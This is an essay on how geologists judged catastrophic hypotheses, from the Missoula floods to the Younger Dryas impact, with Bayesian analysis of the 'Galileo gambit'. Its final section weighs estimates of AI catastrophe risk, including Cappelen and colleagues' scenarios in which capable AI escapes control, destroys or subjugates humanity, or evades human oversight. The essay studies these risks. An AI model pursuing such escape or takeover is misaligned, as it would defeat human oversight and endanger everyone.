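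Nineteen years after the Alvarez paper, geologists had a crater of the right age and shocked quartz from around the world. They are still finding the impact markers together. *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* (2026) describes shocked quartz, spherules and platinum-group metals at the boundary in Mexico. At the same point after the Firestone paper, *PLOS One* retracted two recent papers that supported it. Many critics of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis now treat it as a problem of public misinformation. Holliday and Boslough help to chair a Geological Society of America conference session, *Myths and Misrepresentations surrounding Cosmic Impact claims* (2026), which includes talks on Tall el-Hammam and on the platinum evidence.

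### Velikovsky, Nemesis and Bedout

Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, proposed the most extreme of the rejected hypotheses. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he used ancient myths to argue that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to the Earth around 1450 BC. He attributed the plagues in the book of Exodus to Venus, and further disasters some seven centuries later to Mars.

Just ejecting a body as massive as Venus from Jupiter would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight or nine months. Nobody has suggested a source for that energy or explained how Venus then settled into an almost circular orbit. Greenland ice also provides direct evidence against the disasters. It has countable yearly layers throughout the period, and none contains the debris that such encounters should have spread worldwide.

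Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus would be hot. He attributed the heat to the planet's recent and violent origin, but its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere is enough to explain it. Some astronomers threatened to boycott his first publisher, which then gave up the book. He had reason to complain about this, but the threat is not evidence about Venus's history.

The **Nemesis** hypothesis was much more respectable. In 1984 the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that extinctions over the past 250 million years had peaked about every 26 million years. Two groups of astronomers and physicists proposed that the Sun has a dim companion star, later named Nemesis, which regularly disturbs distant comets and sends some towards the Earth.

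By Kepler's third law, a³ = P² for a companion much lighter than the Sun, where a is its average distance from the Sun in multiples of Earth's distance and P is its orbital period in years. A period of 26 million years puts Nemesis about 88,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, on average, or 1.4 light years away. In 2014 the astronomer Kevin Luhman searched images from WISE, an infrared space telescope, and found no companion. WISE did detect an object only a few times as massive as Jupiter more than 7 light years away, so it should have detected even a very faint star at the distance of Nemesis.

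Adrian Melott and Richard Bambach had also argued in 2010 that extinctions over the past 500 million years recurred too regularly for Nemesis to be the cause. Passing stars would disturb its wide orbit, so the time between extinctions should vary more. Other researchers doubt that the cycle Nemesis was meant to explain exists at all.

**Bedout** is a buried rise in the sea floor off north-western Australia. In 2004 Luann Becker and colleagues proposed that it was the centre of a crater about as large as Chicxulub, and that the impact had caused the end-Permian extinction, the worst known. They reported shock-melted glass in old drill cores and an age of about 250 million years.

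Impact specialists who examined the evidence saw altered volcanic rock, and nobody found quartz with the intersecting planes that identify known craters. Paul Renne and other dating specialists said the argon measurements did not give a reliable age for the supposed impact. Geophysicists showed that stretching of the crust could have produced the rise. Becker had earlier reported extraterrestrial helium inside fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules) from end-Permian rocks. Other laboratories could not reproduce that result, but the 2007 paper she co-wrote with Firestone listed fullerenes containing extraterrestrial helium among the markers of the Younger Dryas impact.

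## What changed geologists' minds, and the part outsiders played

Most geologists in the 1930s rejected Bretz's flood hypothesis, which was later accepted, and most specialists today reject the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis. Initial rejection is therefore a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is true. The table compares the seven main cases.

| Hypothesis | Proposed | Present status | Strongest early objection | Decisive evidence | What the first version had wrong |
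|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missoula floods | 1923 | Accepted by the 1960s | No known source for so much water | Giant gravel ripples on the lake floor (1940) and the scabland bars (1956) | Source, age and number of floods |
| Impact at Meteor Crater | 1891, revived in 1905 | Accepted by the mid-1960s | No large meteorite under the floor | Coesite (1960) | Barringer's millions of tons of buried iron |
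| End-Cretaceous impact | 1980 | Impact accepted by the early 1990s; most specialists now also think it the main cause of the extinction | Volcanoes might have supplied the iridium, and dinosaurs seemed to decline slowly | Shocked quartz (1984) and the crater (1991) | Several years of darkness from dust |
| Drying of the Mediterranean | Early 1970s | Most accept a large fall in sea level but dispute its size | The salt might have formed in a shallow basin or under deep brine | River erosion far down the basin's slopes, though nothing as clear as shocked quartz | Some of the minerals can also form under deep water |
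| Snowball Earth | 1992 | Tropical ice accepted by about 2014; frozen ocean still in dispute | The glacial beds might be debris flows, or of different ages | Magnetism showing tropical latitudes, and matching dates on several continents | The 1998 version blamed the ice for a carbon shift that came before it |
| Giant Cascadia earthquakes | 1984 | Accepted by the late 1990s | No great earthquake in 200 years of records | Drowned marshes (1987), Japanese tsunami records (1996), tree rings (1997) | Likely maximum of magnitude 8.3, probably too low |
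| Younger Dryas impact | 2007 | Most specialists reject it | Another team could not reproduce the spherule peaks | Against it: a blind test and better dating | The markers do not reliably peak together at the boundary |

### Causes, traces and delays

For each of the first six hypotheses, geologists knew of a workable cause before they accepted the hypothesis, even in part. The same was true of continental drift. But knowing of a cause was not enough to bring acceptance. Bretz settled on Lake Missoula as the source of his flood in 1928 and still waited about thirty years for geologists to accept it. Moulton explained in 1929 why Barringer couldn't find the iron he was looking for at the crater, three decades before anyone found coesite there. The Younger Dryas hypothesis had a possible cause from the start, since comets do hit the Earth.

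A known cause may not be necessary either. In the nineteenth century geologists accepted that ice had recently covered much of Europe and North America, but they did not broadly agree on what paces the ice ages until the 1970s. They still argue about what set off Snowball Earth. They also did not need to identify the particular source. In 1984 about 60 percent of the surveyed scientists who chose an answer accepted the asteroid impact, seven years before Hildebrand's team identified the crater.

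Most of the delay was spent waiting for evidence. Once geologists had the decisive evidence, they usually accepted the hypothesis within about a decade. Finding that evidence took three years for the Cascadia marshes, about twenty for the best Snowball Earth dates, 33 for the ripples on Bretz's gravel bars, and 55 for coesite, counting from 1905. This is somewhat circular, because people tend to call evidence decisive if it arrived just before geologists changed their minds. The asteroid is also an exception. Bohor's team reported the shocked quartz in the same year as the survey, so many of those who accepted the impact were probably relying on the iridium.

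Early critics of an impact at Meteor Crater could not have asked for coesite as evidence, because no chemist had made it yet. French (2004), in *The importance of being cratered*, recalls that before 1960 the only accepted proof of an impact was a piece of the meteorite. Geologists could therefore recognise only young craters, and they knew of about a dozen, all less than 4 kilometres across. Once they could use shocked minerals as a test, the count rose from 15 in 1960 to 50 in 1968 and nearly 100 by 1980. A little-noticed 1962 abstract about a Canadian crater had first described the intersecting planes that later identified the end-Cretaceous quartz as shocked. The Alvarez team's supporters therefore already had a test, which is probably one reason they persuaded geologists so much faster than Barringer's did.

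Some good evidence existed early but failed to persuade people. By the end of the 1920s Bretz had described gravel that floodwater had carried up the Snake valley, but few geologists had seen the area. According to Baker, Edwin Hodge of Oregon State College, who thought glaciers had made the scablands, demanded a formal debate with Bretz at a meeting in Pullman, Washington. When the chairman refused, Hodge founded a geological society that could meet there at the same time. Bretz eventually agreed to an informal debate, heard Hodge out, and then suggested that everyone drive to the scablands. On the way he sifted the loess through a kitchen colander. Above a certain height it was all silt, but lower down it held pebbles of basalt and granite. Bretz attributed these to water at least 30 metres deep, but the demonstration could only convince people who made the trip.

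Every hypothesis in the table was wrong about something in its first version, and critics often identified the mistake correctly. Gilluly was right that neither of Bretz's first two sources could have supplied the flood, and the sceptics who asked Barringer to produce his iron were right that he couldn't. Finding a mistake in a catastrophic hypothesis therefore doesn't show that the event never happened.

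### Who the outsiders were

Bretz was an insider by the time he published the flood hypothesis, although he is a favourite hero of popular accounts that present these cases as victories of outsiders over a blind profession. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How did the Channeled Scablands Form?*, he had no formal training in geology when he noticed the Potholes on a map at the age of 27. But he earned his doctorate at Chicago four years later, ten years before he published the hypothesis. An encyclopedia article, *Bretz, J Harlen*, dates his tenure to 1921, while Baker dates the promotion to 1923. A Geological Society of America profile lists him as an assistant professor until 1921, which supports the earlier date. Either way, he had tenure and a seat on the journal's editorial board when his debacle paper came out.

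A. P. Tooth of Lewis and Clark High School in Spokane is a better candidate for the outsider. Baker notes that a 1937 article credited Tooth with the flood hypothesis, and thinks Bretz must have known of Tooth's idea through a friend at the same school. If so, Tooth had the right idea first, but Bretz gets the credit because he spent eight summers collecting the evidence.

Barringer really was an outsider, a mining entrepreneur who hoped to get rich. His drill holes showed that the sandstone under the crater was intact, which was strong evidence against a volcanic pipe. His confidence got the drilling funded, but it also led him to tie the impact hypothesis to a mass of iron that did not exist.

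Luis Alvarez, a physicist, suggested using iridium to measure time, and Asaro and Michel provided the means to detect it. But Luis's son Walter, a geologist, raised the question. A physicist working alone would have had no reason to look at that centimetre of Italian rock. Other laboratories could repeat the measurement, so geologists did not have to trust the team's result.

Luis Alvarez's other methods worked less well in paleontology. He used statistics to argue that the gap of two to three metres between the last dinosaur bones at Hell Creek and the iridium was insignificant. According to Brysse, Archibald replied that the calculation assumed fossils are spread randomly through the rock, when their distribution is uneven because it depends on where the animals lived and how sediment buried them. Later collecting narrowed the gap, so Alvarez was probably right about the dinosaurs, although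 Archibald's objection to the method was fair.

Glen Penfield contributed a magnetic survey that Pemex had commissioned to look for oil. He was a geophysicist, so he was an outsider only to academic geology. Some other useful records came from people with no geological theory to defend. Japanese merchants recorded the damage from a tsunami in 1700, and engineers in Washington made maps and excavations for an irrigation project.

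The study of impact craters is the best example of outsiders leading a change in geology. French calls its early years a "revolution from outside" and names the astronomers Ralph Baldwin and Carlyle Beals among the main contributors, along with a very few geologists such as Dietz and Shoemaker. But Koeberl, in *Craters on the Moon from Galileo to Wegener*, writes that most researchers thought the Moon's craters were volcanic, although Robert Hooke had discussed impacts in 1665. Astronomers outnumbered geologists in the study of the Moon, so many of those who were wrong must have been astronomers. Gilbert, a geologist, made one of the more detailed early arguments for impacts.

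Geologists' training did not stop them from using a reliable test for impacts once they had one. After 1980 ordinary geologists made many of the discoveries, often while looking for something else. Wylie Poag and his colleagues at the USGS were studying the sea-floor geology and water supply of the Chesapeake Bay area when they recognised a buried crater 85 kilometres wide, the largest known in the United States.

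### Hostility between disciplines

In *Origins of the asteroid-impact hypothesis*, a letter to *Physics Today*, White (2021) recalls conferences where people "ridiculed and insulted" the Alvarez team because a physicist had intruded on geologists' territory. Brysse writes that Luis Alvarez also insulted his opponents, dismissing vertebrate palaeontologists as stamp collectors and publicly attacking Clemens's competence. As evidence that his own team had thought about every side of the problem, he mentioned that Michel's husband had once tripped over a *Triceratops* skull.

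The Alvarez team and palaeontologists disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. The team wanted to know what the impact had done, so it set aside species that died out earlier as irrelevant. Palaeontologists wanted to explain the whole pattern of extinctions at the end of the Cretaceous, including the early ones, so to them this seemed like throwing out evidence.

Brysse argues that the palaeontologists' scientific objections were often a cover for social and theoretical ones. The social ones included resentment of physicists who ranked their own science above everyone else's. On the theoretical side, many palaeontologists saw extinction as the removal of poorly adapted species, but no species could have adapted to an asteroid. Some called the impact hypothesis too simple to explain a mass extinction, while others complained that it brought in an asteroid when earthly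 causes would do. The palaeontologist David Raup pointed out that neither complaint tests whether the hypothesis is true.

Hostility is unlikely to have delayed acceptance of the impact itself much, since 56 of the 118 vertebrate palaeontologists polled in 1985 already accepted it and only 12 denied it. All but five of the 56 rejected the claim that it had killed the dinosaurs. Territorial feeling would explain that, but so would expertise, because this was the part of the hypothesis they were qualified to judge and the fossil evidence for it was still poor. Expertise seems the better explanation for those who changed their minds when Ward and others found fossils closer to the boundary.

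According to Brysse, the historian William Glen found that, with one exception, every scientist who had published or publicly supported a gradual, earthly explanation of mass extinction before 1980 kept to it afterwards. Most of those who changed their minds had not committed themselves. In a survey that Brysse ran in 2002 and 2003, 18 of 25 vertebrate palaeontologists blamed gradual earthly causes followed by an impact, and five blamed an impact alone. Those still in training favoured the impact more than those with doctorates did, which would fit views changing slowly as one generation replaces another, but 25 volunteers from a mailing list are too few to establish this.

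Geologists' separation from outside researchers probably did more harm than hostility toward them. Marvin, in *Impact, and its implications for geology*, describes a "yawning chasm" between geology and the study of meteorites, fields that had engaged different groups of scientists since the 1790s. French thinks geologists were slower to accept impact studies because the work began outside geology. He adds that impact studies also competed for attention in the 1960s with plate tectonics, which occupied nearly the whole profession. The clearest case of time lost to separation is Penfield's crater, which Hildebrand heard of about nine years after Penfield announced it.

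### Outsiders who were wrong

In Glen (1994), *The Mass-Extinction Debates*, geologists have good historical reasons to distrust intruders from physics, who mostly turned out to be wrong. Glen's main example, as Brysse recounts it, is Lord Kelvin, the most respected British physicist of the late nineteenth century. Kelvin assumed that the Earth had begun as a molten ball and had been cooling ever since. If heat moves through it only by conduction, as it does along a metal rod, the age is

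t = T²/(πκG²)

T is the starting temperature, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature with each metre of depth near the surface. A steep rise means a young Earth, because the heat near the surface has had little time to escape. With a starting temperature of 3,900°C, κ of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres a second and a rise of 0.036°C a metre, the formula gives about 100 million years. Kelvin later reduced his estimate to between 20 and 40 million years. Many geologists thought this was far too short for the changes they saw in the rocks, but Kelvin's authority made his estimate hard to resist.

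Kelvin's mistake came mainly from his assumption about how the Earth conducts heat. Brysse gives the usual explanation, that radioactive decay heats the Earth's interior, but this mattered less. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, showed that if heat moved more easily through the deep interior than through the crust, the surface could stay warm for billions of years. Heat does move more easily there, because hot rock in the mantle flows slowly and carries heat upward. Physicists later supplied the right answer too, by dating rocks from their radioactivity, which puts the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years.

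Outsiders to geology argued both for and against continental drift. Wegener, who was right that the continents had moved, was a meteorologist. Some of his firmest opponents were geophysicists, who told geologists that such movement was physically impossible. Other geophysicists later found the magnetic stripes that showed these opponents were wrong.

Velikovsky, a psychiatrist who claimed that Venus had passed close to the Earth, offered geologists no measurement they could use. Firestone is a more useful comparison because, like Asaro and Michel, he was a nuclear scientist at the Berkeley laboratory who looked for traces of an impact in a thin, dark layer that marked the disappearance of large animals. The blind test at Lubbock Lake went against his hypothesis, although anyone judging by backgrounds and methods in 2007 might have expected him to be right.

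## What can be inferred from scientists who were rejected and later proved right

Powell (2022), in *Premature rejection in science*, argues that critics of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis are repeating the mistake of the scientists who rejected continental drift. Advocates of many other unpopular ideas reason in a similar way, usually with Galileo as their example. The Galileo gambit is the argument that a rejected claim is probably right because some rejected claims later proved right. Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy* breaks it into steps that come to roughly this:

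1. Someone makes claim X.
2. People ridicule X.
3. People once ridiculed claim Y, and Y turned out to be true.
4. Therefore X is true, or at least deserves more credibility.

The fourth step can be wrong even if the first three are correct. Step 3 shows only that ridicule doesn't rule a claim out. Ridicule would support X only if scientists ridiculed true claims more often than false ones. If they ridicule 90 percent of false new claims and 60 percent of true ones, the likelihood ratio is two-thirds, so ridicule lowers the odds that a claim is true by a third. Carl Sagan made the point in 1979 when he wrote that people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown (quoted in Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks*, 2012).

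The history in step 3 is often wrong too. The physicist James Trefil points out that it was the Church that persecuted Galileo, while European scientists had already been debating a Sun-centred system for a century. Galileo's main argument for it also rested on a mistaken theory of the tides. Wegener was a respected member of the German scientific establishment, which widely debated his book on continental drift. His most direct evidence was a pair of measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe, but the error in them was larger than the movement. Trefil concludes that scientists of the 1930s and 1940s were right to reject drift. That seems too generous to them, since the matching rocks and fossils were a good reason to keep the question open. But nobody had silenced the idea, and Dutch's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that the American geologist Frank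 Taylor published 43 pages on it in a leading journal in 1910.

### The forgotten failures

People who use the gambit also draw on a biased sample. Textbooks describe scientists whose rejected ideas proved right but rarely mention those whose ideas stayed rejected. *The Galileo Gambit* (2005), a blog post, describes the lists of experts' failed predictions that advocates of alternative medicine like to share. Nobody shares similar lists of experts who correctly said that something wouldn't work.

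Geology has had many dissenters who are now forgotten. Ignatius Donnelly, an American politician, claimed in 1883 that a comet had dropped the gravels that geologists attribute to glaciers. Hanns Hörbiger, an Austrian engineer, taught that moons of ice had crashed into the Earth. In *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 4*, Dutch writes that their ideas and Velikovsky's competed for attention with continental drift and meteorite impacts, and he finds it hard to blame scientists for treating them all alike.

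Selection bias can inflate the share of rejected catastrophic hypotheses that appear to have been right. A list made up of the Missoula floods, Meteor Crater, the end-Cretaceous impact, the drying of the Mediterranean, Snowball Earth, the Cascadia earthquakes and the Younger Dryas impact gives a share of 86 percent, because geologists have accepted six of the seven at least in part. Adding the hypotheses of Donnelly, Hörbiger and Velikovsky, along with Nemesis and Bedout, lowers the share to 50 percent, and a search through old journals would presumably lower it much further.

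### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that geologists have rejected 1,000 hypotheses, 10 of them true, and ridiculed the true and false ones equally. Suppose also that a certain kind of physical trace is found for every true hypothesis but for only 1 in 100 false ones, a likelihood ratio of 100.

| What is known about a hypothesis | True ones that fit | False ones that fit | Chance that it is true |
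|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists rejected and ridiculed it | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| It also has one such trace | 10 | About 10 | 50% |
| It has a second, independent trace of equal strength | 10 | About 0.1 | 99% |
| It has a second trace, but half the false ones with the first trace also have the second | 10 | About 5 | 67% |
| It has a second trace, but every false one with the first trace also has the second | 10 | About 10 | 50% |

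If a hypothesis starts with a 1 percent chance of being right, ridicule doesn't change that chance. Two good traces of the catastrophe raise it to 99 percent, but only if they are independent. If a laboratory has sampled the wrong layer, for instance, that mistake can produce both traces, and the second adds little or nothing.

The result also depends on what share of the hypotheses are true. If only one of the 1,000 were true, the first trace would raise a hypothesis's chance of being true to 9 percent, and a second, independent trace would raise it to 91 percent. Nobody knows the real share, because nobody has a full list of the hypotheses that failed.

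### Powell's case for the Younger Dryas impact

Powell gives three precedents: continental drift, impact craters and global warming caused by people. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed that carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth, but according to Powell, scientists dropped the idea within a few years because of a single misinterpreted experiment. In that experiment, reported in 1900, the physicist Knut Ångström found that removing about a third of the carbon dioxide from a tube hardly changed how much infrared the gas absorbed. The result was misleading because heat escapes to space from the thin upper air, where extra carbon dioxide still traps more heat.

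Powell thinks something similar happened after Firestone's team published in 2007. Within four months, Nicholas Pinter and Scott Ishman called the hypothesis a "Frankenstein monster" in a magazine for members of the Geological Society of America, without new measurements. Many geologists probably first met the idea in that article. In 2009, Surovell's team found no magnetic spherules at Topper in South Carolina, where Firestone's team had reported 97 per kilogram of sediment. Powell says Surovell's team skipped the electron microscope, which the original procedure required to tell impact spherules from ordinary ones. He lists 17 papers, published between 2010 and 2021, that relied on this study to cast doubt on the hypothesis.

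This complaint is fair, because seventeen citations of one study are still only one test. Critics who treated them as more were counting the same evidence repeatedly. Powell also offers much more than the Galileo gambit. He argues that later researchers found the markers at 56 sites, and he concludes that there is a strong case for promoting the hypothesis to a theory.

The three precedents don't make the Younger Dryas impact more likely, because they were selected from ideas that were later accepted. In 2004 the physicist Brian Josephson used a similar argument for cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur in a tabletop cell at about room temperature. In his abstract for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he complained that the major journals had suppressed mounting evidence for it. Most physicists still reject cold fusion. If scientists' past mistakes made the Younger Dryas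 impact more likely, they would also make cold fusion more likely.

The case therefore depends on the markers, and Powell relies on a doubtful rule to judge them. He writes that errors by Firestone's team "would have destroyed existing peaks and could not have produced them." If that were true, one positive result would outweigh any number of negative ones. But a laboratory can easily produce a peak by counting the wrong grains. In the Baffin Bay study that PLOS One retracted, some of the supposed spherule fragments were shells. One core also had a peak outside the Younger Dryas boundary that was as large as another core's peak at the boundary.

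Powell says Surovell's team should have called for blind tests and exchanges of samples. The blind test at Lubbock Lake had already begun in 2007, and its results went against the hypothesis.

The 56 sites are also weaker evidence than one might expect from so many. At least 12 have only one of the six markers Powell counts, and the markers at a site usually depend on a single date for a single layer. Many of the reports come from overlapping groups of researchers. Two of these researchers, James Kennett and Allen West, reviewed Powell's manuscript.

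Most of the evidence that has emerged since Powell's paper appeared in January 2022 has weakened his case. He conceded that nobody had corroborated shocked quartz at the boundary but reported that a search was under way, which led to the 2025 paper that PLOS One retracted. He also thought that the crater under the Hiawatha Glacier might be the right age, but geologists ruled that out two months later. His most impressive convert was the oceanographer Wallace Broecker, a leading authority on the Younger Dryas, who decided that the platinum in the Greenland ice proved an impact. Broecker never accepted that the impact had killed the mammoths, and the platinum now seems to have arrived too late to have started the cooling.

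Both sides have kept arguing about who must prove what. In *Rebuttal of Sweatman, Powell, and West* (2024), Holliday's group puts the burden of proof on the hypothesis's supporters, who it says have failed to answer their critics. Sweatman, Powell and colleagues, in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.’s comprehensive Gish gallop*, reply that scores of peer-reviewed articles have corroborated it. (A Gish gallop is an attempt to bury an opponent under a heap of weak arguments.)

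In NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 1*, a review of an earlier book by Powell, the geologist Steven Dutch suggests two shortcuts for outsiders. The first is that people who say "science has been wrong" are nearly always defending an old idea against a new one. The second is that scientists who turn sarcastic or conspiratorial are on the losing side. Neither helps much in deciding whether a comet hit North America. Powell is an exception to the first because he was defending the newer idea. The second counts against both sides, since Pinter and Ishman called the impact hypothesis a monster and Powell's group accused its critics of a Gish gallop.

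Powell's practical advice is better than his conclusion. He says scientists should encourage further research on a new hypothesis that has data behind it instead of condemning it early. His own list of sites, which draws on about fifteen years of published work, shows that they largely did.

### What the vindicated cases do show

Some geologists dismissed true hypotheses with great confidence and without looking at the evidence, as Alden did with the scablands and Lyell with the rising land around the Baltic. Barringer accused the USGS of doing the same at Meteor Crater.

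These cases don't show that a scientist must investigate every strange idea. If 990 of 1,000 rejected hypotheses are false, someone who ignores them all will be right 99 percent of the time and save years of work. But it is a mistake to treat the other 1 percent as zero and refuse to examine contrary evidence, such as gravel that slopes the wrong way for the accepted explanation. Even careful investigation can lead to the wrong answer, as it did when Gilbert tested both explanations of Meteor Crater.

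### Extraordinary claims

Pinter and Ishman opened their article with the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Sagan made it popular in a 1979 book that discussed levitation and visits by alien spacecraft. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi had demanded "extraordinary proof". *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles. Hume argued that a miracle contradicts everything people have observed about the laws of nature, so the testimony for it must outweigh all that experience.

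The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later put this idea in terms of probability. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 999,999 white balls and one black one. A witness, who gets the colour wrong once in 1,000 times, reports that the ball was black. The prior odds of black are 1 to 999,999 and the likelihood ratio is 999, so the chance that the ball was black is about 0.1 percent. A second, independent witness who was equally reliable and also reported black would raise it to about 50 percent.

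On this reading, the maxim means that a claim with low prior odds needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio, but the evidence doesn't have to be of any special kind.

Deming objects that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" in his maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", so people can use the maxim against any idea they dislike. He would reserve it for claims that a huge number of observations directly contradict, such as the claim that a stone can hang in the air. He argues that a flying machine was never extraordinary in this sense, because the stones that people had seen fall had no wings or engines. He thinks Pinter and Ishman misused the maxim.

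Deming is right that novelty is not evidence against a claim. But he also says that if a new experiment differs from earlier failures in even one respect, the failures no longer count. No two experiments are identical, so by that standard nobody could learn from a failure. He also equates extraordinary evidence with a very large number of observations. The philosopher Robert Larmer takes the phrase to mean evidence that is strong in quality as well as quantity, which fits geology better. Coesite from a few samples did more to settle the origin of Meteor Crater than thousands of pieces of iron had.

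Powell complains that what counts as extraordinary is in the eye of the beholder. For an impact, though, it is possible to put a rough number on it:

1. A body more than 4 kilometres wide, the size Firestone's team thought necessary, hits the Earth perhaps once in 10 million years. The chance of one in any particular century is about 1 in 100,000.
2. The climate swung abruptly some 25 times in the last glacial period, which lasted about 100,000 years. About one century in 40 therefore contains the start of such a swing.
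3. If a large impact always caused one, the fact that the climate did swing 12,900 years ago multiplies the odds of an impact by 40, to about 1 in 2,500.

Supporters of the hypothesis would then need markers with a combined likelihood ratio of 2,500 to reach even odds. They could argue for a lower figure by citing the extinctions, which didn't accompany the earlier swings, although human hunters may have caused them. They could also meet the requirement without the extinctions. Two independent markers, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, would raise the probability to about 80 percent.

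### When a lack of precedent counts

Critics often call a claim extraordinary because nothing like it has ever happened. How much this should lower the prior odds depends first on how long people have kept records. The table uses e^(−t/τ), the same formula that gave the chance of a quiet 200 years in Cascadia, with t set to the roughly 5,000 years of written history.

| Average time between events (τ) | Chance that 5,000 years of records contain none |
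|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.7% |
| 5,000 years | 37% |
| 50,000 years | 90% |
| 10 million years | 99.95% |

The lack of a precedent is strong evidence against an event that supposedly happens every thousand years, but very weak evidence against one that happens every 50,000 years or more. The records would probably contain no example of the rarer event even if the claim were true.

The absence of a recorded event counts against a hypothesis only if the conditions for the event also existed while people were keeping records. No ice sheet has dammed the rivers of western Montana since the invention of writing, so the absence of a recorded flood from Lake Missoula was not evidence against Bretz's hypothesis. This is the sound part of Deming's point about stones and flying machines.

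Finally, the event must be one that would have left a record. Velikovsky's disasters would have left traces in the yearly layers of Greenland's ice, so the absence of such traces is strong evidence against his claims.

A short record doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but it does mean that the prior probability has to come from other evidence, such as smaller events of the same kind or a count of the possible causes. In 1956, de Laubenfels used other evidence to estimate correctly how often a 10-kilometre asteroid should strike, although no impact of that size had been recorded.

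## Who bears the burden of proof for an AI catastrophe without precedent

De Laubenfels could estimate how often large asteroids strike because astronomers had seen one pass close by. People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually mean that systems more capable than humans will escape control and kill or permanently subjugate humanity, or that someone will use such systems to do it. Nothing like this has happened, and writers disagree about whether other evidence can support a probability estimate and who must produce that evidence. They mostly draw on the examples of space shuttles, banks and tobacco, so the comparisons with geology here are not theirs.

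### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can reliably estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster needs either a reference class (a set of similar past events, such as an insurer's record of car accidents) or an accepted theory from which to calculate. They say forecasters of extinction by AI have neither and must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should restrict people's freedom because of judgements that reasonable people can reject.

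In a 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for forecasters with good records on ordinary questions was 0.38 percent. Those records don't show which group is right, because forecasts of rare events take a very long time to test. Suppose one person gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.1 percent. If none of them happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second person is only about 2.5.

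Asking more researchers doesn't help much either. In a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned. The two results are compatible if many researchers think the risk is real but worry more about other things.

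Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probability estimates are unreliable. But an estimate based on an accepted theory can also be wrong, as Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was. Not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is low, and a government that does nothing until someone produces a reliable estimate is acting as if the probability were close to zero.

Part of the dispute is about how much an argument can establish without data. A comment on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes machine-learning researchers who doubt that abstract theoretical arguments alone can support strong conclusions. Geologists had the opposite complaint about Wegener, who had data but no theory of what force was strong enough to move a continent.

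### Asking sceptics how humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask people who expect humanity to survive AI to explain why. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of the premises is false. They describe four possible accounts of which one is false and why, which they call survival stories. The percentages in the table are the chances that different imaginary people give each story, assuming that the stories above it have failed.

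| Survival story | Main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | Progress has been fast, and AI may help to improve AI | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race that none can stop alone | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
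| Alignment: the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control create conflict | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard is fallible, and small risks add up | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **65.6%** |

The bottom row multiplies the four chances of failure, which for the "alignment fan" gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties rule out the strong optimist's numbers and that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 percent. To get a chance below 5 percent, someone who is 80 percent sure of a plateau of either kind must also be more than 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work.

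The 5 percent figure from Cappelen and colleagues covers "a few thousand years", so it isn't comparable with forecasts for this century. Spread evenly over 3,000 years, it comes to less than 0.2 percent a century. Their case against oversight also depends heavily on the long horizon. A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to 63 percent over a thousand years, but if the yearly risk halved every century, the total would level off at about 18 percent. Cappelen and colleagues expect the yearly risk to rise and fall, depending on whether safety techniques or AI capabilities are advancing faster. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how the risk changes over time.

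The estimate also depends on the number of stories. Four stories with a 50 percent chance each leave a 6.25 percent chance of destruction, while eight would leave about 0.4 percent. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead lists the steps that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster. Adding steps to such a list can also lower the estimate.

Dung, in one of four published replies, sensibly concludes that neither side can treat its own view as the default. He treats survival stories as giving an upper bound on the risk, because leaving out a way to survive makes the risk look too high, and destruction stories as giving a lower bound, because leaving out a way to be destroyed makes it look too low. His example of a missing survival story is a world with many powerful AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it.

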